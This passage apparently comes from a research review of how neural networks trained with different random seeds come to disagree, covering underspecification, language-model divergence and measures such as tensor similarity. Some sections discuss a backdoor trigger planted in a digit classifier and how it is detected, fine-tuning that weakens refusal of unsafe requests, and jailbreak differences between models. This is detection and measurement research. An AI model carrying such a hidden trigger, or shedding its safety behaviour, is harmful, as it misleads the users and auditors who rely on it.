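The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but two copies disagreed on 50.9 per cent of the images on average. On ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 24.5 per cent. Copies of BiT, a larger network with a much larger training set, disagreed less often, but their disagreement rate still more than doubled, from 9.4 per cent on the ImageNet photographs to 25.3 per cent on the unfamiliar ObjectNet ones.

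The medical case studies are smaller. In one, ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in their random parameters at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had 287 images and the standard set had 3,712, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the new one.

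D'Amour and colleagues also tested another ten networks, which classified skin conditions. For each of four skin types, they compared how much accuracy varied between the networks with how much it varied on random groups of the same size. Only one skin type differed clearly from the random groups (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence, and they call it exploratory.

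They also analysed a simple network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary inputs. But someone who knows the weights of one can find a small shift of all the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other. Each network is sensitive to a different shift, which its ordinary test error doesn't reveal.

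### Later work on underspecification

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several networks together and, to make them differ, penalised any two that responded to the same small changes in an input. A second penalty kept the networks sensitive to realistic changes, because otherwise they could avoid the first by differing only on meaningless patterns of pixels. Three networks trained this way to answer questions about pictures gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the pictures.

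Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot be used to choose the network that will do best on unfamiliar data, unless we make further assumptions. This is compatible with the straight lines that Baek and colleagues found between accuracy on old and new datasets, because those lines covered hundreds of classifiers with very different accuracies. Among copies whose accuracies differ by a tenth of a point, such a line predicts almost no difference on the new data, so it cannot explain the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found. Teney and colleagues used a special training objective, and they note that different starting parameters are not always enough to produce very different networks.

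Large differences between seeds can also appear very close to the data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. Their test accuracies averaged 99.47 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each network, a program tried to prove for 100 test images that changing every pixel value by up to 0.007 could not alter the network's label. It succeeded for 54 per cent of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points.

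Part of this spread comes from the choice of 0.007. At 0.006 the program succeeded for 82 per cent of images on average, and at 0.008 for 22 per cent, so a small difference in how much change a network tolerates makes a large difference to its score. The program also had five minutes per image, and failing to find a proof in that time doesn't mean the label can change. Some networks may have scored lower because they were harder to analyse.

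The standard deviation was at most 11.8 points for networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. Le and Cao also checked whether networks that did well on half of the images did well on the other half. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars photographs. Picking the seed with the best score therefore does not guarantee robustness on other images.

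### A common path through prediction space

Other studies have found that networks with very different designs and training methods behave much alike. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, covering six architectures, three training algorithms, different amounts of regularisation and augmentation, and ten seeds. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 sets of predictions.

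They treated each set of predictions as a point in a prediction space, and measured how far apart two points were with the Bhattacharyya distance:

d_B(f, g) = −(1/N) · Σₙ log( Σ_c √( pₙ(c)·qₙ(c) ) ).

Here pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to label c for image n. If the networks give the same probabilities for an image, the inner sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The less the two distributions overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger the distance.

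Unlike the KL divergence, this distance is symmetric, but it also violates the triangle inequality. For forecasts of a 50, 90 and 99 per cent chance of rain, the distance is 0.112 from the first to the second, 0.025 from the second to the third, and 0.256 from the first to the third, which is almost twice the sum of the other two.

Mao and colleagues calculated the distances separately on the 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images. With ten labels, the prediction space for the training images has 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map reproduced 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between the networks, by a measure similar to the share of variance explained. For the test images, the figure was 63 per cent. During training, most networks followed similar paths from near-uniform guesses towards the correct labels. The architecture affected the path most, while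 the training algorithm and regularisation had much less effect. A large network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but moved along it faster.

They also repeated the random-label experiment with one configuration, without augmentation or regularisation. After fitting random labels, the networks rejoined the usual path, typically within three epochs of training on the correct labels. This result is more reassuring than that of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the set-ups differed. Liu and colleagues fitted several randomly labelled copies of each image, and found that test accuracy fell further as they added copies.

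All the networks start out giving each class roughly equal probability, and successful training brings them close to the correct labels. Both ends of their shared path on the training images are therefore nearly fixed, which makes the shared path less surprising. The test images are more informative because training doesn't force the networks to agree on them. The architectures separated more clearly on those images, though networks of the same architecture still tended to make the same mistakes.

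Networks on a common path can also differ greatly. The median test error was 39.7 per cent for fully connected networks and 9.6 per cent for large residual networks, although both kinds fitted the training images almost perfectly. Two networks with these error rates disagree on at least 30 per cent of test images. The map covers whole training runs, so the large distances between early and late predictions probably account for much of the 76 per cent it captures. Smaller differences between finished networks can easily fall in the remaining 24 per cent.

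### Fifty transformers that agree

The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from number theory. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) used different seeds to train 50 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each transformer received 128 numbers calculated from an elliptic curve, which is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and had to classify the curve as rank 0 or rank 1. A curve has finitely many solutions in fractions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1.

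On the test curves, pairs of transformers agreed on 99.2 per cent of predictions on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8 per cent. Their parameters were much less alike. Konda took weighted averages of each pair's parameters, moving in steps from one transformer to the other, and recorded the lowest accuracy along the way. The barrier, defined as 1 minus that accuracy, ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.56, so for a typical pair, at least one of the averaged networks did no better than guessing.

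Konda did not match up the transformers' hidden units before averaging, so differences in the order of the units could alone produce large barriers. The barriers therefore don't show that the transformers work differently inside.

High accuracy accounts for much of the agreement. The transformers were wrong on about 0.9 per cent of curves, so two of them would agree on 98.2 per cent even if they never made the same mistake. They actually agreed on 99.2 per cent, so they disagreed on 0.8 per cent of curves instead of 1.8 per cent. There are only two possible answers, so a typical pair must have shared more than half of its mistakes, which is evidence of similarity but less striking than 99.2 per cent agreement.

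The test set also overlapped with the training set, since 60.4 per cent of its curves had the same input numbers and rank as a different training curve. If all the disagreements fell on the other 39.6 per cent, the disagreement rate there would be about 2 per cent.

Konda concludes that all 50 transformers effectively compute the same function. The test supports this only for curves like those in the dataset, which all have a conductor of at most 10,000. The conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's arithmetic complexity. On curves with larger conductors, the transformers could agree just as often or much less.

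There is some reason to expect the 50 transformers to keep agreeing. Konda examined a representative one in detail and found that several of its most important units use almost exactly the same input weights as the Mestre–Nagao sum, a known formula for estimating the rank. All 50 give more attention to the inputs at prime-numbered positions, which the formula uses. If they all rely on this formula, they should behave similarly wherever it dominates their output. But Konda did not establish the full mechanism in each transformer, and the formula does not determine what they do when it gives an unclear answer.

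### From measured inputs to others

Mao and colleagues found that a map built from the training images preserved distances between networks on the test images almost as well as one built from the test images themselves. However, the two sets come from the same source, so a random sample from one is already informative about the other.

The ImageNet experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is a more demanding check because it tested the same networks on two kinds of photograph. The ResNet-50 copies disagreed about twice as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, so testing on ImageNet alone would have made the networks look more consistent.

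Ordinary training therefore seems to avoid most of the mathematically possible functions. With correct labels and the usual training methods, separate runs tend to behave alike on inputs similar to the training data. Their differences usually grow as inputs become less familiar, by an amount that must be measured for each new kind of input. None of these experiments tested for a rare trigger such as the black diamond in the house-number reader.

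### Similar representations with different predictions

Another possible reason to expect the networks to agree on new inputs is that they work alike inside. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity in one of its hidden layers, often the last one before the output. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations designed to fool them, have very similar representations. They suggested that studying one such network might be enough to understand the rest.

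In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether robust networks also make similar predictions. They compared up to seven designs on ImageNet, trained against image alterations of increasing size. As the networks became more robust, their representations became more alike by four measures, but the networks assigned the same label less often.

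Lower accuracy explains part of this fall, because networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. Robust training reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, for example, from 75.8 to 62.8 per cent. Agreement rose relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allowed, but it remained well below the maximum, so the similar representations had not produced similar predictions.

The predictions diverged at the final layer. This layer turns the representation into a score for each label, and two networks can do this differently even if their representations are identical. Suppose the representation of an image is (1, 0.9). One network uses the first number as its score for "cat" and the second as its score for "dog", so it predicts "cat". Another does the same but multiplies the second number by 1.2, which gives "dog" a score of 1.08, so it predicts "dog".

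To test this explanation, Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layers of the most robust networks and trained new ones on the same representations. Most pairs of the resulting networks agreed more often than the original pairs, even though the new networks were less accurate. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new final layer performed poorly. Representations were no less similar for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed, and were slightly more similar by three of the four measures.

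Robustness was not reliably linked to similar representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, most of the measures showed no clear trend for ordinary images.

The result also depended on the test images. Klabunde and colleagues made "inverted" images by altering a photograph until one network's representation of it nearly matched its representation of a photograph of something else. These images contain mainly those features of the second photograph that the network uses. More robust networks agreed with each other more on inverted images but less on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

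## Language models with matching scores on the same tests

An early study of language models found networks that matched on a standard test but differed sharply on sentences built to expose a shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task, in this case deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the answer.

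Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, and two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the sentence pairs on average. But a model can take a shortcut on this task by answering "implies" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swapped pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent. The worst run always answered "implies" and the best did so about a third of the time, so they disagreed on 66.2 per cent of these pairs.

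The runs all did well on sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer. Nearly all failed on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Average accuracy on the swapped pairs was only 19 per cent, so most runs relied heavily on the shortcut. The extent of this reliance varied with the seed, which makes this a case of underspecification.

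*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that runs that handled unusual sentences relatively well lie in different valleys of the loss landscape from runs that relied on the shortcut. The position of a run's parameters therefore gave information about how it handled these sentences that its standard test scores did not.

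### Growing apart while improving

McCoy and colleagues' runs all started from the same pretrained BERT. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how far apart language models end up when they share only their design and data, with seeds that differ from the start of training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. At each saved point in training, they averaged the KL divergence between pairs of models over 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile.

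The distance between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | Distance between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing, so all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context, in different ways |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in the larger models | To use the context in more similar ways |

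The loss fell throughout, even while the models were growing apart. This can happen when models learn the same things in a different order. Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, and two equally common contexts, where A always follows the first and B always follows the second. Two models that have learned only how common the tokens are give each token a probability of 0.5, so their loss is 0.693 nats and the KL divergence between them is zero. One model then learns the context for A and gives A a probability of 0.9 there, while the other learns the context for B equally well. Each model's loss falls to 0.40 nats, but the average KL divergence between them rises to 0.44 nats. Once both models have learned both contexts, their loss is 0.11 nats and the divergence is zero again.

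Real models did not complete the last step. The larger ones moved back towards each other faster, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The slow return started around the time the models got better at using distant context. Researchers link this ability to induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also make training more stable, but the only evidence is that the two changes coincide.

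Averaging over tokens hides large differences. By the end of training, the models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare tokens than before training. The divergence ranges from 0.01 to 2.9 among the example tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues list. Rare tokens include many names and technical terms, so two models can agree closely on most of a sentence and still differ on the word that matters most to its meaning.

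The same phases broadly appeared when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. A set of BERT models with different seeds also grew apart and then slowly closer, though no saved models from the earlier phases were available. All the text was in English, and 4,662 tokens is only a few pages. The learning rate also rose gradually during the first steps, which may have affected the timing of the early phases. Model size is a more serious limit, because the largest model had 410 million parameters and the trend across sizes suggested that bigger models would agree more.

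### Convergence in larger models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, confirm that trend in models with up to 9.7 billion parameters. They pool several models' predictions by averaging their log probabilities, exponentiating the averages and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The spread is the models' average loss minus the pool's loss. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities, and it doesn't depend on which token comes next. For two models, it equals the Bhattacharyya distance that Mao and colleagues used for image classifiers. If the models' predictions are close, the spread, corrected for the number of models in the pool, is about half the average KL divergence between two of them.

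The table shows results for the smallest and largest models in three families, measured on web pages from 2026. The models in each group differ only in random seed.

| Family | Parameters | Average loss (nats per byte) | Spread (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.915 | 0.047 |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 |
| DataDecide | 7 million | 1.064 | 0.038 |
| DataDecide | 1.3 billion | 0.510 | 0.021 |
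| Delphi | 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 |

In every family, larger models are closer together. The spread falls slowly, roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.14 and 0.20. Halving the spread takes 32 times as many parameters if γ is 0.20, and about 140 times as many if it is 0.14.

The Delphi estimates rest on only three seeds per size, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out Pythia runs with unusually high losses, which makes the remaining runs look more alike. The larger Delphi models also trained on far more text than the smaller ones, so the extra text could explain some of the convergence. But in small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, the amount of data made little difference to the spread after an early stage, so size is probably the main cause.

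The spread also depends on the text. It was higher for chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes in musical notation and computer-checked proofs, sometimes several times higher, but on all of them it was still smaller for larger models. It fell more slowly with model size for tokens that were hard to predict than for easy ones, so hard tokens make up a greater share of the disagreement in larger models. This matches what Fehlauer and colleagues found for rare words.

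As Delphi models grow, the spread between models with different seeds shrinks more slowly than their excess loss, which is their loss above the lowest possible on this text. If that minimum is 0.334 nats per byte, the average excess falls by about two-thirds, from 0.331 with 447 million parameters to 0.113 with 9.7 billion. The spread falls by only about half, so as a share of the excess loss it rises from 9 to 14 per cent. The exact shares depend on the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows.

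Pooling the models' predictions removes only the part of the excess loss that comes from their disagreement. The remaining 86 to 91 per cent is error the models share, so close agreement between seeds is not strong evidence that the models are right. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites two 2025 studies with similar results for models from different sources. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even if they come from different developers.

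### Small average differences and whole texts

Two models can have a low average distance and still produce different texts. Each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change everything after it. If two models produce different tokens at 1 per cent of positions, independently from one position to the next, the probability that they produce the same 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

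*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) measures this effect by making a small change to a model partway through training and comparing it with an unchanged copy after further training. When the change was made at one sensitive point, none of the texts that the two copies wrote 1,000 steps later were identical, even though each copy always chose its most probable token. The copies still gave the same answers to 87 per cent of benchmark questions. When the change was made at a less sensitive point, 75 per cent of the texts and 99 per cent of the benchmark answers were the same. The pattern appeared in small models and in one with 1.485 billion parameters.

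The average loss hides most of the difference between two models' outputs, because reversing the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens barely affects the loss at that position but can change the text that follows. Benchmark scores can hide it too, since gains and losses in correct answers may balance out, as they do in compressed models.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

Most people who adapt a language model start from one that someone else has trained. Versions of the same model therefore share most of their training, which makes them more alike. For the small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, a fitted formula predicts about 63 per cent less spread between two copies that separate halfway through training than between two independent runs, and about 82 per cent less if the copies separate with a tenth of training left.

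Even so, the seed used in fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each run with five seeds, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share each model fulfilled, which they call its harmfulness score. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every case, although the training examples contained nothing about safety.

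The size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, the same training gave a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference may come from randomness in how the models write their answers, because testing a single model five times also gave different scores. When the models always chose the most likely token, this randomness disappeared, and any remaining differences came from the seed. The comparison also relies on another language model to judge which requests were fulfilled, and its judgements don't always match those of people.

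The finding that fine-tuning reduces safety is therefore more reliable than any single estimate of the size of the reduction. Researchers who compare two methods of preserving safety by running each one once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

The seed of the original training seems to matter more for models that go through safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 such models and found that those from the same original run refuse nearly the same prompts, while those from separate runs on the same data agree noticeably less.

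### Similar scores before further training

Besides differing in their current outputs, two models can differ in how they respond to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) looked for this in models with 1 billion parameters.

They took a model partway through training, after 49 billion tokens, and made six copies, which they call branches. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was general web text. Another was safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revisions of those drafts. All the branches then went through the same instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers to requests. Some of the examples taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

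After instruction tuning, the web and safety branches scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The safety branch did not refuse more often. Lu and colleagues then gave both branches the same preference training, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely. The preferences were mainly about helpfulness, and both branches became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

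| Requests | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety text had an effect that did not show up in the earlier scores, and its position in training also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two branches the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. The branch that got the safety text second lost 34.8 points on XSTest, while the branch that got it first lost 50.7.

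The effect also occurs outside preference training. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches reached about 59 per cent accuracy, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by only 6.1. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern under preference training, with falls of 25.3 and 10.5 points respectively. That result is weaker evidence because the two Pythia branches started with different refusal rates.

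The difference between the branches shrank as the last 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. It was 9.1 points when those tokens came after 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point difference varied so much between seeds that it could be zero. A final stage of this size would matter little to a model already trained on trillions of tokens, though a proportionally larger one might have an effect.

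The safety branch also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The experiment is better evidence that similar models can respond differently to training than that safety text is a good choice for the last stage of training.

### The same function, trained further

Lu and colleagues matched the branches' scores but not their individual outputs, so the KL divergence between the branches may already have been well above zero after instruction tuning. A better distance might therefore have predicted what happened next.

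*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) rules this out as a general solution, using two transformers that compute exactly the same function. A transformer determines which earlier tokens to use by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, called the query and key matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the transformer's output unchanged on every input, so any distance between the two functions is zero. This is a rescaling symmetry like those in ReLU networks.

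Training treats the two versions differently. Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product, and suppose that training tries to bring the output to zero. With weights of (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the output is 1. Adam, a common training method, initially moves each weight by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. If that amount is 0.01, the outputs after one step are

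0.99 · 0.99 = 0.980,

9.99 · 0.09 = 0.899.

A step of 0.01 is a tenth of the weight 0.1 but a thousandth of the weight 10. For the two networks to keep computing the same function, the larger weight would have to move by more and the smaller one by less. Kim proves that no standard training method does this when both networks use the same learning rate. The result covers plain gradient descent, Adam and methods related to Adam.

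Kim also tested the effect on a transformer with 123.8 million parameters by pausing its training, rescaling pairs of matrices and resuming. The rescaling hardly changed the loss at the restart, but by the end of training the rescaled model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) was 3.78 higher than that of a model that continued without rescaling. Restoring the balance between the matrices as training continued reduced the gap to less than 0.02.

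Measuring the distance between the functions, even over every possible input, could not have predicted this gap, because the functions were the same at the restart. Predicting how a model will respond to training requires information about its parameters and the training method. How often this causes trouble in practice is less clear. Kim created the imbalance deliberately, and rebalancing made almost no difference to models that had trained without the imbalance.

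## Distances that do not depend on one dataset

A network's weights determine its output on every input, so a comparison based on the weights could cover inputs that no probe set contains. Subtracting one network's weights from another's doesn't work, because parameter symmetries let networks with different weights compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who planted the backdoor in the house-number reader, developed a measure called tensor similarity that avoids this problem for networks whose outputs are polynomials.

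### Bilinear layers and tensor similarity

Tensor similarity requires networks built from bilinear layers. In such a layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, instead of applying ReLU to one sum. With one output, the layer computes

f(x) = Σ_h d_h · (l_h·x) · (r_h·x),

where l_h and r_h are the two lists of incoming weights of unit h, and d_h is its outgoing weight. The output is a quadratic polynomial. An extra input fixed at 1 allows linear and constant terms too, but the example below leaves it out.

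One network has a single hidden unit, which computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Another has two hidden units, which compute x₁·x₁ and x₂·x₂, and it subtracts the second product from the first. Both networks output x₁² − x₂², but the first has five parameters and the second has ten, so we can't compare them by subtracting their parameters.

We can instead write each network's coefficients in a table, where the entry in row j and column k multiplies x_j·x_k. The one-unit network has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the two-unit network has (1, 0) and (0, −1). The tables differ even though the networks compute the same function, because x₁·x₂ equals x₂·x₁ and the two off-diagonal entries therefore affect the output only through their sum. Symmetrisation replaces each of these entries with their average. In the one-unit network, −1 and 1 both become 0, so its table matches the two-unit network's. Two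 bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tables match.

Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two symmetrised tables, treated as lists of numbers. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 only if one table is a positive multiple of the other. A similarity of 1 therefore guarantees that there is a positive number λ such that f(x) = λ·g(x) for every input x. Two classifiers with a similarity of 1 give every input the same label, but their confidence can differ, because multiplying all the scores by 3, for example, makes the probabilities more extreme.

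### An average over Gaussian inputs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues weight the table entries so that the similarity also equals an average over inputs:

sim(f, g) = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √( E[f(x)²] · E[g(x)²] ),

where each input value independently follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For one bilinear layer without the extra input, the average in the numerator is

E[f(x)·g(x)] = 2·(sum of products of matching entries) + (sum of f's diagonal)·(sum of g's diagonal).

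Let f(x) = x₁² − x₂² and g(x) = x₁², whose table has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The numerator is 2·1 + 0·1 = 2. The same formula gives 4 for f with itself and 3 for g with itself, so we can calculate the similarity without running either network, and it is 2/√(4·3), or about 0.58.

Tensor similarity is closely related to the L2 function distance. If we rescale both networks so that their average squared output is 1, the squared L2 function distance between them under Gaussian inputs is 2 − 2·sim. The measure therefore does depend on an input distribution, but one that gives some weight to every region of input space. Two different polynomials can't agree throughout any region, so any difference between them contributes to the average squared difference.

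A difference can still be very small on average and large at some inputs. If we add 0.01·x₁·x₃ to x₁² − x₂², the similarity to the original is above 0.9999. But at the input (10, 10, 10), the original outputs 0 and the altered version outputs 1.

Stacking layers makes the tables enormous, because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. With three layers and 128 inputs, one output's table would have about 77 quadrillion entries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building this table by working through the two networks one layer at a time, with a few matrix multiplications for each.

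Symmetrising the full table of a deep network takes too much computation, so the calculation symmetrises each layer separately, which can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁·x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²·x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. For deep networks, a similarity of 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but a low similarity does not prove that they differ.

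### Detecting a hidden trigger

The network that reads house numbers has a single bilinear layer, so it does not have this problem. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved copies of the network before and after they added a hidden trigger to the training images. The altered network followed the trigger 96 per cent of the time and still classified 81 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

They then measured how clearly each kind of comparison separated the two periods. The contrast in the table is the average similarity between saved networks from the same period minus the average similarity between networks from different periods.

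| What they compared | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for the affected digit only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Images with the trigger give the clearest contrast, but using them requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, and comparing its scores one digit at a time also points to the digit that the trigger affects. Comparing raw weights had an advantage in this test because all the networks came from one training run and their hidden units kept the same order.

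The test is easier than most real audits because it includes networks from before the change, whereas an auditor who receives one finished network has nothing to compare it with. A drop in similarity also doesn't show that a change is harmful. Similarity for the digit 9 also dropped when the researchers added that digit to the training data or removed it again. They don't report a false-alarm rate.

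A single bilinear layer may also be an unusually favourable case. A quadratic polynomial can't form a narrow bump between data points, as ReLU units can, so learning to respond to a rare mark probably changes the output on many other inputs, including Gaussian noise. Polynomials of much higher degree can change more locally, and a trigger in a deep network might have a smaller effect on the output for other inputs.

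### Limits of Gaussian inputs and special architectures

Images with Gaussian pixels look like static, which no user would supply. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how much this matters with small networks that find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They trained networks on nine input distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on each distribution. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions.

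The exception, with a correlation of 0.61, was a distribution in which the fourth number was always −10. The networks learned never to choose the fourth position, so many of their weights hardly affected the answer. Tensor similarity still counts those weights, so it can show a large difference between networks that behave alike on every input they will receive. This typical error is the opposite of a probe set's, which is to miss differences.

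The restriction to polynomial networks is more serious. Most current language models contain non-polynomial functions, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace these with products and cite evidence that the resulting models perform about as well as standard ones. Their own largest example is a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They doubt that any measure for ordinary networks can be independent of data, unaffected by symmetries and practical to compute.

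### Comparing where hidden units switch on

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes a distance for ordinary ReLU networks. It compares the activation regions of hidden units, where a unit's region is the set of inputs that turn it on. The distance between two units is the fraction of their combined region, by volume, where only one of them is on. For example, suppose the input is a number between −10 and 10, one unit is on above 0, and another is on above 2. The combined region has length 10, and only the first unit is on between 0 and 2, so the distance is 2/10, or 0.2.

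This distance is a metric on activation regions and needs no dataset. But calculating exact volumes becomes infeasible when there are many inputs, so Kutomanov replaces each region with a signature, which lists whether the unit is on or off at each of a set of sample points. In practice, therefore, the method needs a probe set, although the points can be artificial. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units, Kutomanov calculates that about two million points are enough to estimate how often each unit is on to within five percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence.

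The method compares two layers by pairing their units so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then averaging those distances. Swapping or rescaling units does not change the result. In the only experiment, two networks with 32 hidden units were trained to classify whether a point lies inside an ellipse, and both were about 99 per cent accurate. The distance between their hidden layers was 0.17, and the distances within pairs ranged from 0.004 to 0.83. It's hard to say whether 0.17 is small because the experiment compared no other networks.

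The method also leaves out how the next layer uses the hidden units, since it measures only when they switch on. A network that outputs max(0, x) and another that outputs −max(0, x) have identical activation regions, so the distance between their hidden layers is zero, yet their outputs have opposite signs for every positive x.

### Searching for disagreements

A fixed probe set may contain few inputs on which two networks differ, so some researchers search for such inputs. *DeepXplore* (2017) repeatedly adjusts an input until the networks give it different labels. It also tries to activate hidden units that earlier inputs left inactive, and it keeps each adjustment within limits the user sets. If a search could change the colour of a red ball, it would soon turn the ball blue and find a disagreement between the two toy classifiers, which sort by shape and by colour, even if the original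 pictures contained no blue balls.

Changing pixels freely can produce unrecognisable images. *SINVAD* (2020) therefore searches among images from a generative model, a network trained to produce plausible pictures. It changes the generative model's internal description of a picture instead of the pixels, and favours changes that increase the difference between the two classifiers' probabilities.

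The more recent *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) also searches through a generative model, but rewards variety as well as disagreement so that the search doesn't keep finding near-copies of one image. It needs only the classifiers' outputs. On eight pairs of image classifiers, it found four times as many disagreements as an earlier method with the same testing budget.

A search can prove that two networks differ, and the inputs it finds often suggest how. Because the search looks for disagreements, the number it finds doesn't measure how often the networks disagree. If it finds none, the networks may agree, or the search may have missed the inputs on which they differ. For instance, a generative model trained on ordinary house numbers is unlikely to produce one with a hidden trigger.

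Language models are harder to search because small changes to a prompt can change the whole answer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations, then has a third model describe systematic differences in their answers. These descriptions make the differences easier to interpret but cover only the chosen prompts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks inside the models for features that only one of them has, and recommends doing this before other checks.

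Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of networks compute different functions, but no efficient test can tell them apart by only querying them. A method that gives stronger guarantees has to use the weights.

### Proving a bound on the largest difference

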